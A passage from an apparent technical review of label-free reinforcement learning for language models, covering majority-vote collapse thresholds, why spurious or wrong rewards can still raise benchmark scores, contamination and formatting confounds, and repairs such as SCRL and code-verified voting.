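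Ding starts with a problem that has two possible answers, + and −. Let $p$ be the probability that the model answers +, and let $z = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}$, so that $z$ is zero when both answers are equally likely. Each training step samples three responses from the model and rewards those that give the majority answer.

Under GRPO, a unanimous vote has no effect, so only two-to-one splits count. A split in favour of + has probability $3p^2(1-p)$, and a split in favour of − has probability $3p(1-p)^2$. The difference between them is $3p(1-p)(2p-1)$, so on average an update moves $z$ in proportion to the drift

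$$F(z) = p(1-p)(2p-1)$$

The simpler training rule that Ding uses in most experiments has exactly this average update, and GRPO's is $\sqrt{2}$ times as large. The drift is zero at $p = 0.5$, where each side wins equally often. It is strongest at $p = 0.79$, or $z = 1.32$, and fades as $p$ approaches 1 because nearly all votes are then unanimous.

Now suppose that half the problems lean toward + and half lean equally toward −. Their pushes on the shared weights cancel. Then a little sampling noise raises $z$ by 0.1 on every problem:

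| Values of $z$ before | Values after | Drift of + problems | Drift of − problems | Average drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and −0.5 | 0.6 and −0.4 | +0.067 | −0.047 | +0.010 |
| 2 and −2 | 2.1 and −1.9 | +0.076 | −0.084 | −0.004 |

In the first row, the problems that lean toward + push harder than the others, so the average push is toward + and the shared shift grows. In the second row, where the model is more certain, they push less hard than the others, and the shift shrinks. The boundary is at $|z| \approx 1.32$. Below that value, where $p$ is between 0.21 and 0.79, a population of problems amplifies any shared bias.

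### A race with a critical size

To connect the problems, Ding writes each one's value as $z_i = u_i + \lambda v$. Here $u_i$ belongs to problem $i$ alone, $v$ is a parameter that all the problems share, and $\lambda$ is how strongly $v$ affects each of them. With $N$ problems and a learning rate $\eta$, the average change per update is

$$\frac{dz_i}{dt} = \frac{\eta}{N}F(z_i) + \eta\lambda^2\langle F\rangle$$

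where $\langle F\rangle$ is the average drift over all the problems. The first term is each problem's separate sharpening, which gets slower as $N$ grows because each problem appears in fewer updates. The second term is the shared shift. It does not slow down, because every update changes $v$ whichever problems are in the batch. $\lambda$ appears squared because it governs both how strongly a problem pushes on $v$ and how strongly $v$ pushes back.

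The outcome therefore depends on whether the problems sharpen enough to leave the unstable range while the shared shift is still tiny. If they do, each keeps its own answer. If they sharpen too slowly, the shift grows until it overturns the answers of the problems that lean the other way.

Let every problem start at a distance $a$ from zero. By the time they reach the edge of the unstable range, the shared shift has grown by a factor of

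$$\left(\frac{F^*}{F(a)}\right)^{\lambda^2 N}$$

where $F(a)$ is the drift at the start and $F^* \approx 0.096$ is the drift at the edge. If the initial shift has size $\delta$, collapse occurs roughly when the final shift reaches 1. Solving for $N$ gives the critical size:

$$N_c \approx \frac{1}{\lambda^2}\cdot\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\ln[F^*/F(a)]}$$

If $a = 0.5$, the model gives its preferred answer 62% of the time. Then $F(a)$ is 0.0576, the ratio $F^*/F(a)$ is 1.67 and its logarithm is 0.514. With $\delta = 0.01$ and $\lambda = 0.1$, the critical size is $4.61 / (0.01 \times 0.514)$, or about 900 problems. At 100 problems the shift would grow only from 0.01 to 0.017, while at 900 it would grow a hundredfold. Doubling $\lambda$ to 0.2 reduces the critical size to about 225.

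This account fits the experiment with 600 updates. With 32 problems, the model sees each one hundreds of times and soon settles on an answer. With 16,384, it sees each one about once, so it still hasn't settled on an answer to most of them after all 600 updates to the shared weights.

The numerical agreement is less impressive, because Ding did not measure $\lambda$ in a language model and a suitable value could match almost any threshold. The observed threshold lies between 128 and 512, and choosing $\lambda = 0.19$ would give a predicted threshold of 256.

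### What the simulations found

Ding first simulated these equations with the noise put back, by drawing random batches and taking real votes. Initially, 80% of the majority answers were correct, and the answers were evenly split between + and −. In runs that collapsed, the voting reward reached 0.999 while accuracy fell to 50%, because every problem ended with the same answer. Near the critical size, chance determined whether a run collapsed, usually within the first 100 passes through the data.

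| What varied | Critical number of problems |
|---|---|
| Baseline ($\lambda = 0.1$, $a = 0.5$) | 536 |
| Shared coupling $\lambda$, from 0.035 to 0.28 | 5,750 down to 60 |
| Initial confidence $a$, from 0.15 to 1.1 | 189 up to 8,740 |
| Problems per batch, from 8 to 128 | 355 up to 765 |
| Responses per vote under GRPO, from 3 to 16 | 548 up to 1,557 |

The baseline came out well below 900, partly because a problem starting at −0.5 changes sides before the shared shift reaches 1. The noise also acted like an initial shift of about 0.02, not the 0.01 assumed in the example, which lowered the baseline further. The formula therefore predicts how the threshold changes better than it predicts the threshold's value. In the simulations, the critical size fell as $\lambda^{-2.2}$, close to the predicted $\lambda^{-2}$.

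When all the problems started outside the unstable range, the model's answer didn't change on any of them, even with very large training sets and, in most of these runs, ten times as much training. Training on a mixture of problems could still lead to collapse. When the model was undecided on 30% of the problems and confident on the rest, the critical training-set size was about 14,700.

Ding's result for larger votes seems to contradict the experiments with real models by He et al., in which training collapsed earlier with 16 or 32 responses per problem than with eight. The two results may be compatible, because the studies measured different things. Ding adjusted the step size so that different group sizes trained at similar speeds, then recorded whether the model collapsed, while He et al. did not adjust the learning rate and recorded when it collapsed. Their run with eight responses lasted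 only one pass through the data, so it may also have been heading for collapse, but more slowly.

The critical size also depends on the optimiser. Ding used plain gradient descent in most simulations, but developers usually train language models with Adam or a variant, which rescales each weight's updates. With Adam and $\lambda = 0.2$, the critical size rose from about 100 to 899.

Sharing weights across problems can also protect a model from collapse. If becoming more certain of its answer to one problem also makes the model more certain of its answer to each of the others, all the problems leave the unstable range sooner. Ding added this kind of coupling to the simulation, and once it was strong enough, no run collapsed at any training-set size up to 32,768 problems. Whether more data raises the risk of collapse therefore depends on how training on one problem affects the others.

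### Tests on a small Transformer

Ding then trained a two-layer Transformer, a tiny version of the architecture behind large language models. Each input was six digits, and the correct answer was + if the first three digits had a larger sum than the last three. Ding first trained the network briefly with labels to give it some initial skill, then switched to a voting reward that used no labels. The 924 runs varied the version of the network, the training-set size and the random seed.

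In the ordinary version, collapse became more common as the training set grew. For one starting network, it happened in none of six runs with 16 problems and in all six with 512 or more. Raising the sampling temperature, which makes the network less certain, also made collapse more common.

The most direct evidence for the mechanism came from a modified network that processed each input twice, once with the two halves swapped, and subtracted one output from the other. This design suits the task because swapping the halves always reverses the correct answer. The subtraction also cancels the effect of any weight change that raises the output equally for every input, which removes the shared push toward + or −.

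None of the 168 runs with this network collapsed. Ding then restored the shared push by adding one adjustable number to every output. When that number's influence was at least as strong as a problem's influence on its own answer, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is good evidence that a shared direction causes the collapse in this network. A language model has many such directions, and one subtraction could not remove them all.

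Predicting which runs would collapse was much harder. Before each set of runs, Ding measured how strongly an update on one problem affected the others, and put these measurements into the simulation. The simulation gave an average collapse probability of 46%, but 71% of the real runs collapsed. It correctly predicted the more common outcome in 71% of the groups of six runs, while always predicting collapse would have been correct in 73%.

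The predictions were more useful for ranking runs by their risk of collapse. When a run that collapsed was paired with one that did not, the collapsed run had the higher predicted risk in about 87% of pairs, though much of this accuracy came from distinguishing the networks with no shared push. For one confident network, the theory predicted essentially no growth of the shared shift, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. The theory's errors arise partly because it treats the connections between problems as fixed, while training changed them a great deal in some networks. This does not explain the wrong prediction for the confident network, because its connections changed fairly little.

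### Balanced answers that are still wrong

An obvious remedy for collapse to a single answer is to reward variety across problems. Ding added a bonus $\beta H(\bar p)$, where $\bar p$ is the average probability of + over a batch, $H$ is its entropy and $\beta$ sets the size of the bonus. The bonus is highest when the batch is evenly divided between + and −. The model can still become certain of its answer to each problem.

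Near $z = 0$, the voting reward makes a shared shift grow at a rate proportional to $1/8$, and the bonus reduces this factor to $1/8 - \beta/4$. A $\beta$ above $1/2$ should therefore stop the growth. It did so in the simulations, and accuracy stayed near its initial level.

In the Transformer, the same bonus prevented collapse to a single answer. Seven of eight runs collapsed without it, but none of 24 did with $\beta$ at 0.5 or more. In those 24 runs the answers stayed balanced, but accuracy still fell to about 50%. The network had learned to answer with high confidence using a rule that divided the inputs fairly evenly but had nothing to do with the sums.

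Ding explains that the network has other shared directions, which push some problems toward + and others toward −. The bonus does not oppose these, because they leave the overall balance unchanged. Once the bonus has blocked the strongest shared direction, the next strongest can take over. A varied set of answers is therefore not a reliable sign that training has gone well.

### Predictions for pretrained models

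Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, tested a related theory on three pretrained language models. They used multiple-choice questions and LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. They tried to predict which answer the model would settle on for each question.

When two answers start out almost equally likely, a few chance votes can decide between them. In one simulated example from Hwang and colleagues, the second most likely answer won 30% of the time. Once an answer has won, the result is hard to reverse. The researchers counted a question as decided when an answer reached a probability of 95%, and in the runs they continued for 300 steps, none of 1,792 decided questions later changed its answer.

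Shared weights also affect which answer wins, because an update that makes a third answer less likely can also lower the probability of whichever leading answer the model represents more like it. Hwang and colleagues measured these side effects before training and used them to simulate the votes. The simulations predicted the outcomes better than a statistical model fitted to those outcomes, including when 64 questions shared the same weights. A simpler theory that ignored the side effects matched the results only when they set its step size 12 to 40 times too large.

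Measurements before training can therefore be informative in a pretrained model, which Ding did not test. But a training set of 64 questions is well below the size at which Qwen3-1.7B-Base collapsed, and forecasting which answer will win on each question is different from forecasting when the model will give the same answer to every question.

### Ranking models by how soon they collapse

He et al. propose choosing a base model with the test described earlier, which measures how long a model lasts when trained on a voting reward. They call the update at which reward accuracy falls below 1% the Model Collapse Step.

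The seven models came from the OLMo, Llama and Qwen families and collapsed after 14, 19, 22, 112, 128, 172 and 195 updates. The researchers compared these counts with how much each model improved on AIME 2024 when trained with labels. Three models collapsed within 22 updates and the other four lasted over 100, so the correlation may mostly reflect a difference between two groups of models. Seven models are too few to show whether the test can separate two good candidates. But the ranking stayed fairly stable when the researchers changed the number of responses or the batch size.

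The token estimate assumes 7,000 tokens per response and eight responses per problem. Training all seven models with labels on 17,000 problems would take 6.66 billion tokens. The collapse runs had 662 updates in total, with 32 problems per update, or 1.19 billion tokens. The actual reduction could differ, because responses often stop well short of the limit and collapsed models may write very short ones.

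He and colleagues compared their test with pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ responses is correct. The gap between pass@256 and pass@1 predicted the gains from labels less reliably than their test did. Pass@k also works poorly on multiple-choice questions, since 16 random guesses among four options include the right one 99% of the time.

Rahman and colleagues found a similar pattern when training with true labels on eight maths problems. Llama 3.2 3B reached its highest training reward after 55 steps and gained 11 points on MATH-500, while Qwen2.5-1.5B took 170 steps and gained 32. But Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps and gained 30, so a slower rise in reward did not always mean a larger gain.

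He et al. interpret the Model Collapse Step as a measure of how well a model's confidence matches correctness. Sharpening alone would seldom bring reward accuracy below 1%, so the step probably also reflects how quickly updates on some problems spoil the answers to others. In Ding's theory, this happens sooner when a model is less certain.

The test might not need labels if it tracked how often the most common answer appears across all the problems. A steep rise would reveal a collapse to a single answer, such as 0. It would miss the failure in Ding's Transformer with the entropy bonus, where accuracy fell to chance even though the answers stayed varied.

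## Why training on wrong votes can still help

A voting reward makes a model's majority answer to a problem more likely, even when that answer is wrong. In several experiments, accuracy on other problems still rose, at least in short runs, when nearly all the pseudo-labels were wrong. This is unexpected, because reinforcing wrong answers should make the model worse.

### Gains from problems the model got wrong

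He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on six MATH-500 problems, one run per problem, with the average log-probability as the reward. On all six, the highest-reward response was wrong for most of training. They also tracked two problems outside the training data that the model initially got wrong, and its answers to both became correct.

Those two problems were unusually likely to improve. They were the only two that went from wrong to right in the 25-problem experiment described earlier, so almost any training that made the model more certain might have corrected its answers to them. The result shows that making the model more certain on one problem can make it more certain on another, but it doesn't show how often this helps.

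Their other experiment used a voting reward on 32 problems from DAPO-17k. They chose problems for which a single wrong answer made up more than 40% of 64 sampled responses. Each vote during training used only eight responses, so one or two of the 32 votes were right by chance in the early steps, but none were after step 100. The model's responses increasingly agreed on wrong answers, yet its scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 improved.

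He and colleagues attribute this to localised overfitting, which is also how they explain why small training sets are stable. Localised overfitting could explain why the wrong answers did no damage elsewhere, but not why the scores rose.

### Errors that cancel and errors that add

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, suggest that training on wrong votes can still help because GRPO adds up the gradients from a whole batch and uses the sum to update weights that all the problems share. They estimate that with 64 or more problems in a batch, a problem's own gradient causes less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that problem. A wrong label then has little effect unless the error it adds to the gradient points the same way as the errors from other problems.

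Suppose that a gradient has two entries, the first for general skill at mathematics and the second for something irrelevant, such as a preference for short answers. The model votes on four problems and gets two wrong:

| Problem | Vote | Gradient from true labels | Gradient from votes, errors cancel | Gradient from votes, errors add |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Right | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
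| 2 | Right | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| 3 | Wrong | (1, 0) | (0, 3) | (0, 3) |
| 4 | Wrong | (1, 0) | (0, −3) | (0, 3) |
| Sum | | (4, 0) | (2, 0) | (2, 6) |
| Cosine with the true-label sum | | 1 | 1 | 0.32 |

When half the votes are wrong, the model still moves in the right direction at half speed if the errors cancel, but it mostly learns to write short answers if they add up.

Real errors rarely cancel exactly, but unrelated errors mostly cancel in a large batch. If the vote is wrong on half of 400 problems, and each wrong vote adds an error of 3 with a random sign, the useful entry sums to 200 and the other typically to about 42 in size. The cosine is then 0.98. If all the errors have the same sign, the cosine stays at 0.32 however large the batch is.

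Wilson and colleagues write the voting update as

$$G_{\text{vote}} = (1-\beta)\,G_{\text{true}} + E_\perp$$

where $\beta$ is the part of the true-label update that voting fails to deliver, and $E_\perp$ is the part at right angles to it. They prove that the relative size of the second part is

$$\frac{\|E_\perp\|^2}{\|G_{\text{true}}\|^2} = \varepsilon\,\frac{s_e^2}{s_g^2}\cdot\frac{1+(\varepsilon B-1)\rho_e}{1+(B-1)\rho_g}$$

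Here $B$ is the number of problems in the batch, and $\varepsilon$ is the share with wrong votes. The terms $s_e$ and $s_g$ are the typical sizes of the errors and the true-label gradients, and $\rho_e$ and $\rho_g$ measure how closely the errors and the gradients, respectively, align across problems. If $\rho_e$ is zero and $\rho_g$ is not, the ratio shrinks toward zero as $B$ grows, even if most votes are wrong.

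### How closely voting tracks true labels

To test this, the researchers stored a compressed gradient for every response, from which they could calculate the update that any reward would have produced. Even two true-label updates differ if they come from different problems, so the comparison needs a correction. Let $X$ be the cosine between a voting update on half of the problems and a true-label update on the other half. Let $Y$ be the same cosine for two true-label updates and $Z$ for two voting updates. The estimated cosine for a very large batch is then

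$$c_\infty = \frac{X}{\sqrt{YZ}}$$

For Qwen3-1.7B-Base, the estimate was $0.834/\sqrt{0.842 \times 0.831}$, or 0.997. On all five models tested, from the Qwen and Llama families, the estimate equaled 1 within its margin of error.

Wilson and colleagues then calculated it for other rewards, using the same responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base:

| Reward | Responses with the wrong reward | $c_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|
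| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| True labels, some reversed at random | 20% | 1.01 |
| True labels, some reversed according to length | 20% | 0.29 |
| True labels, more reversed according to length | 31% | −0.13 |
| Self-certainty | – | 0.90 |
| Learned reward model | – | 0.98 |
| Response length | – | −0.42 |

The second and third rows have the same error rate, but reversing labels at random leaves the direction intact, while reversing the labels of the longest correct and shortest wrong responses nearly destroys it. Sampling error can push the estimate slightly above 1. A reward that favours one kind of response on every problem is therefore riskier than one whose mistakes vary from problem to problem. Latent-GRPO would have this weakness if it favours standard endings, but nobody has measured its errors in this way.

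The damage depends on more than how closely the errors align with each other. The learned reward model's errors were more closely aligned than the length rule's, yet its update pointed in almost the right direction. Perhaps much of what those errors shared lay along the true-label direction, where an error changes only the size of the step.

These measurements exclude problems on which every response has the same true reward, which for Qwen3-4B-Base were 92 of the 256 problems in the first batch. Judging by the reported accuracy of the votes, none of these problems had a correct response, so any vote on them had to be wrong. Including them raised $E_\perp$ from 43% to 75% of the size of the true-label update. The estimate for a very large batch was still 0.985, with a margin of error that included 1.

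### Where voting falls behind

Wilson and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B-Base twice on the same sequence of problems, once with votes and once with true labels. They tested it on the 134 hardest MATH-500 problems, almost none of which were in the training data. The original model's majority answer was wrong on 66 of them. After 20 steps of training on votes, 13 of those 66 majority answers had become right, about three times as many as resampling alone would change. Only three of the 68 majority answers that had been right became wrong.

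Training on true labels still worked better than training on votes. On all of MATH-500, the accuracy of the majority answer among 64 responses rose from 74.7% to 77.2% with voting and to 84.5% with labels. The accuracy of single responses rose much more, by 24 points with voting and 26 with labels. Voting therefore mostly taught the model to give its majority answer more consistently, and improved the majority answers themselves less.

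Small errors may also build up. The average cosine between voting errors from different steps was 0.03, much less than the 0.40 for true-label gradients but more than the 0.001 for a random reward. The researchers measured this over only nine steps, while the full runs had 26. Voting runs by He and colleagues took much longer to collapse, so the early measurements are compatible with later failure, including the kind that Ding attributes to a shared push on the answers.

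The votes also need to come from the current model. At step 20, the original model's majority answers were almost as accurate as the current model's (33% against 35%), but they produced only 63% of the true-label update, compared with 98% for the current model's answers.

### Rewards that are random or deliberately wrong

An improvement in accuracy doesn't require a reward that is even partly right. Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on rewards that ranged from true labels to coin tosses. Its accuracy on MATH-500 started at 49.4% and rose as follows:

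| Reward | What earned a reward of 1 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| True labels | The correct answer | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | The original model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Wrong labels | A majority answer known to be wrong | 24.1 |
| Random | Any response, with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
| Format | Any response with a boxed expression | 13.8 |

For the wrong labels, they kept only the problems on which the original model's majority answer was wrong and rewarded that answer. Training on these labels recovered more than four-fifths of the gain from true labels. The experiment is a larger version of one that He and colleagues ran with 32 problems.

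The results depended heavily on the model family. The general-purpose Qwen2.5 models also improved with wrong labels, but random rewards helped the smaller ones less reliably. Two versions of OLMo 2 7B improved substantially only with true labels. Llama models gained little from random or wrong rewards, and some got worse. Shao and colleagues also tested TTRL on these models and found consistent gains for Qwen but few for the others.

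The wrong labels may have contained some useful information. Shao and colleagues suggest that many were close to the true answer, so the responses that matched them used mostly sound reasoning. A response also had to give a readable answer to match a label. Neither explanation works for rewards assigned by coin toss, which give every response an expected advantage of zero.

Clipping is one proposed explanation for why random rewards can help. It limits how far one update can move a token's probability. If the limit is 20%, the update stops raising the probability of a token that started at 0.1 once it reaches 0.12. A token at 0.9 never reaches its limit, because 20% more would exceed 1. Over many random updates, this could favour whatever the model already tends to write.

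Before training, Qwen2.5-Math-7B wrote Python code in the reasoning of 65% of its responses, although it had no way to run the code. Those responses were much more accurate than the rest. Training with random rewards eventually raised the share of responses with code to about 95%. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its accuracy by 15 points without any training, but the same opening lowered Llama 3.1 8B Instruct's accuracy by 22 points.

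The role of clipping is still in dispute. Without it, random rewards produced no similar gain over 650 steps, but results from further runs with other random seeds rose or fell by chance. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) disputes that clipping explains the gain. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of the debate that describes the question as open, that paper found the effect of clipping too small to provide a signal and also saw gains outside the Qwen family.

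### Better formatting or remembered answers

A model can also score higher because it has learned to present its answers properly. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, found that the official chat template sharply reduced the accuracy of untrained Qwen2.5 base models. Much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent improvement from reinforcement learning only restored the accuracy it had without the template. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu make a similar criticism of several papers, including one by Shao and colleagues. They argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model with a good prompt, which requires no training.

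Formatting may also account for part of the agreement Wilson and colleagues measured. About a third of Qwen3-4B-Base's responses initially had no answer the grader could read. Both rewards gave those responses zero, so training on either would teach the model to finish with a readable answer. Their figures also imply that including the 92 problems with no correct response made the voting update about 36% longer along the true-label direction. Votes on those problems could not reward correct answers, so they must have reinforced something else that true labels also reinforce. Readable answers are an obvious candidate, but Wilson and colleagues did not compare either update with one from a format reward.

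The other possibility is benchmark contamination, meaning that the test problems were in the model's pretraining data. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each problem and asked them to continue:

| Model | Benchmark | Rest of the problem reproduced exactly |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | MATH-500 | 54.6% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AMC | 42.2% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | 20.0% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2025 | 0% |
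| Llama 3.1 8B | MATH-500 | 3.8% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B also gave the right answer to 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems. Shao and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Random and wrong rewards each added about 10 points on AIME 2024. On AIME 2025, which is newer than the models, no reward except true labels added more than 4.5 points. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) examines the internals of Qwen2.5 models and argues that such rewards activate shortcuts to memorised answers.

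Wu and colleagues then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on newly generated arithmetic expressions, which it could not have memorised. Rewards based on true labels steadily improved the model, random rewards made training unstable without a reliable gain, and rewarding only incorrect answers quickly ruined the model. The researchers concluded that contamination was the main reason for the earlier gains.

But contamination cannot be the whole explanation. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained checkpoints of OLMo 2 7B with random rewards on newly generated word problems. Average gains were 4 points for a checkpoint from the end of ordinary pretraining and 27 points for a slightly later one, taken after developers had begun adding selected task-focused data. The later checkpoint started at 13.5%, and four of its eight runs reached 59% or more. The effect was erratic,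 though, and the average change for later checkpoints was sometimes negative.

They also replaced the training questions with random tokens, keeping only the instruction to solve a maths problem and the required answer format. Accuracy on real problems still rose from 20.5% to 68.5% in the best of 32 runs. Without the instruction, no run exceeded 23%. Because the training prompts contained no problems, the model had no answers to learn or recall, so it must have strengthened a general way of responding to maths questions. The 68.5% is optimistic, since picking the best run requires labels.

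### Controls that separate the explanations

Each explanation predicts that the gain will disappear, or survive, under different conditions:

| Explanation | Control | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Better formatting | Compare with the original model's best prompt, and train with a format reward | Explains much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's gain |
| Remembered answers | Test on problems newer than the model | Gains from random rewards shrink or become erratic |
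| A useful habit, such as writing code | Prompt for the habit without training | Helps Qwen2.5-Math, harms Llama |
| Sharpening that is right on other problems | Count corrected majorities on unseen problems, compared with resampling | 13 of 66 corrected, three times the rate from resampling |
| A reward that identifies correct answers | Train with random rewards for the same number of steps, over several seeds | Random rewards sometimes come close |

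The 32-problem experiment by He and colleagues did not include a format reward or a random reward for comparison, and its two benchmarks are older than the model. The gain could therefore come from better formatting, contamination or helpful sharpening. Wilson and colleagues' corrected majorities are stronger evidence that sharpening can help on unseen problems, because formatting has less influence on a vote among 64 responses. But MATH-500 is also older than their model, and they did not train with a random reward either.

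An early gain is therefore poor evidence that a reward identifies correct answers. This includes gains from Latent-GRPO, which Zhang and colleagues did not compare with random rewards. Testing whether a reward identifies correct answers requires checking it against labels. A wrong vote does not necessarily make training harmful, because its effect depends on the other errors in the batch. Masking wrong votes, a repair described in the next section, should matter most when the same kind of mistake recurs across many problems.

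## Repairs: abstaining, checking and buying a few labels

In *When Self-Belief Misleads*, Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested whether wrong votes cause long voting runs to collapse. (This is a different team from the two earlier ones with a first author named Wang.) They trained three Qwen3 base models for two passes through DAPO-17k, about 540 updates, and compared every vote with the correct answer. One version used all the votes, and another gave zero weight to each problem whose vote was wrong. Accuracy rose at first and then fell quickly with all the votes, but remained stable when the wrong ones were excluded. They saw the same pattern with Phi-4-mini, a model from another family, and on logic puzzles.

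When the majority vote is correct, each response gets the same reward that a label would give it. Masking therefore amounts to training with labels on the problems the majority already gets right, so it is not surprising that training stayed stable. But both versions used the same settings, so the experiment does show that the settings alone did not cause the collapse. The result is also compatible with that of Wilson and colleagues, who found that the errors from wrong votes mostly cancel, because their runs lasted only 26 steps.

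Masking needs a label for every problem, so it is useful for diagnosis but impractical as a repair. Practical methods try to detect or outvote wrong majorities with less information.

### Abstaining from close votes

Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, use only information that the model's own responses already contain. Their method, SCRL, rewards the most common answer only if

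$$p_1 \ge 0.375 \qquad\text{and}\qquad p_1 - p_2 > 0.125$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the shares of the most common and second most common answers. If the vote fails either test, no answer counts as correct.

Abstaining is useful because GRPO reinforces each majority response more strongly when the majority is weaker. If a fraction $f$ of the responses earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, each response in that fraction gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(1-f)/f}$. This advantage is 1 when half the responses agree and 3 when only a tenth do, even though an answer with a tenth of the votes is more likely to be wrong.

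SCRL also marks some answers as wrong. An answer gets a negative label if its share is below 12.5% and the responses that give it have at least the group's average token entropy. The complete reward is

$$R_i = p(a_i)\,\mathbf{1}[a_i = a^{+}] + \left(p(a_i) - 0.125\right)\mathbf{1}[a_i \in N] - 0.1\left(\bar H(a_i) - \bar H\right)$$

Here $a^+$ is the accepted majority answer, if there is one, and $N$ is the set of answers marked wrong. $\bar H(a_i)$ is the average entropy of responses with answer $a_i$, and $\bar H$ is the average for the group.

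Yan and colleagues trained on each benchmark's own questions, as Zuo and colleagues did. With 32 responses per vote, accuracy was as follows (Minerva consists of quantitative science problems):

| Model | Reward | AIME 2025 | AMC | MATH-500 | Minerva | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | Majority vote | 2.6% | 39.4% | 66.9% | 31.6% | 25.0% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | SCRL | 8.4% | 41.5% | 68.2% | 29.5% | 25.7% |
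| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Majority vote | 16.8% | 65.7% | 85.7% | 14.5% | 25.5% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SCRL | 26.9% | 66.9% | 85.6% | 41.6% | 25.4% |

The larger model's average lead is 7.7 points, but 5.4 of those come from Minerva, where plain voting peaked at 14.5% and then got much worse. The two gains on AIME equal about two and three problems out of 30, and both shrank to 3.8 points with 64 responses per vote.

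Most of these training sets are small enough for plain voting to remain fairly stable, so the results provide little evidence about long runs on thousands of problems. Plain voting did collapse when the 3B model made ten passes through MATH-500, and Yan and colleagues shortened that run to four passes.

The negative labels may help more than abstaining does. Removing the abstention rule lowered the 3B model's score on AIME 2025 from 8.4% to 3.9%. Keeping the rule but removing the negative labels lowered it to 1.2%, which is worse than plain voting and worse than before training. On AMC, removing the rule made almost no difference.

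The negative labels were nearly always right on AMC, which is to be expected because most rare answers to a hard problem are wrong. But the correct answer may be rare too, and the entropy test is supposed to keep it from being labeled negative. Correct responses to AIME 2024 problems did have lower entropy on average than incorrect ones (0.208 against 0.288), but this comparison pools easy and hard problems, as the ones for CLUE and self-certainty did.

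SCRL did worse than plain voting on Minerva with the 3B model. Yan and colleagues attribute this to the model's limited knowledge of physics, which left its answers scattered. Correct answers also split their votes because they came in several forms, perhaps with different rounding. SCRL then abstained so often that there were few correct answers to train on.

A confidently wrong majority passes both tests because they depend only on how the votes are distributed. If five of eight responses share a mistake and three are right, the shares are 62.5% and 37.5%, and SCRL rewards the mistake. SCRL would abstain in the earlier example, where 40% of responses gave the wrong answer and 35% gave the right one. Stricter thresholds would exclude more votes, but a mistake shared by 95% of responses would pass almost any threshold.

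Discouraging rare answers can also lift a wrong answer over the threshold. Suppose a wrong answer has 34% of the votes, the right one has 20%, and the rest are scattered. If training halves the weight of the scattered answers relative to these two, the wrong answer's share rises to 44% and the right one's to 26%, so the vote now passes both tests.

Nor does abstaining always leave the model unchanged. Suppose that three of eight responses give a wrong answer, three give the right one and two give different answers of their own. No answer earns a positive or negative label, so the entropy term is the entire reward:

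| Answer | Responses | Average entropy | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 3 | 0.25 | +0.002 | +1.03 |
| Right | 3 | 0.27 | 0 | 0 |
| Others | 2 | 0.30 | −0.003 | −1.55 |

As with Latent-GRPO, a trivial difference produces a full-sized update, here toward the wrong answer. This follows from the published formulas, and skipping such groups would avoid it.

### Checking answers by running code

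*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* finds that wrong majorities become much more common as difficulty rises across MATH-500, AMC and AIME 2024. For Qwen3-4B-Base, Wilson and colleagues' figures imply that the initial majority answer was wrong on about half of the hardest MATH-500 problems, compared with about 17% of the others.

The paper's method, T3RL, adds information from outside the model by running code. For each response, a second copy of a language model writes a short Python program to recompute the answer from the problem. An interpreter runs it, and the response counts as verified if the program's output matches its answer. A verified response then gets five votes and an unverified one gets one:

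$$a^{*} = \arg\max_a \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\mathbf{1}[a_i = a] \qquad w_i = \begin{cases}5 & \text{if verified}\\ 1 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Among the eight responses to 17 × 6, the wrong answer, 96, beat 102 by four votes to three. If each verified response counts as five votes and the code verifies all three responses that gave 102, the right answer wins by 15 to 4. If the code verifies only one, the right answer still wins, by 7 to 4. With perfect checking, a right answer given by 11% of the responses could beat a mistake given by 50%.

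The rest of the training works as it does with an ordinary vote. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, accuracy at each difficulty level of MATH-500 was:

| Reward | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 95.0% | 88.0% | 85.0% | 69.7% | 47.0% |
| Weighted vote | 95.2% | 88.2% | 87.3% | 72.0% | 49.0% |

The paper emphasises that the relative gain grows with difficulty, from 0.2% to 4.3%. The absolute gain is about two percentage points at each of the three harder levels, so the relative gain grows there because the starting scores are lower. On AIME 2024, the model scored 20.8% with the weighted vote and 15.8% with the ordinary one. Four other models gained between 0.6 and 3.8 points on AIME. The ordinary-vote scores come from Zuo and colleagues' paper where possible, so some of these comparisons are between different setups.

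Only part of the benefit comes from running code. When a model of the same size judged the responses without running any, the AIME score was 18.3%, halfway between plain voting and the full method. Letting the trained model run code itself and voting on the results was worse than plain voting, probably because mistakes in using the tool added to mistakes in reasoning.

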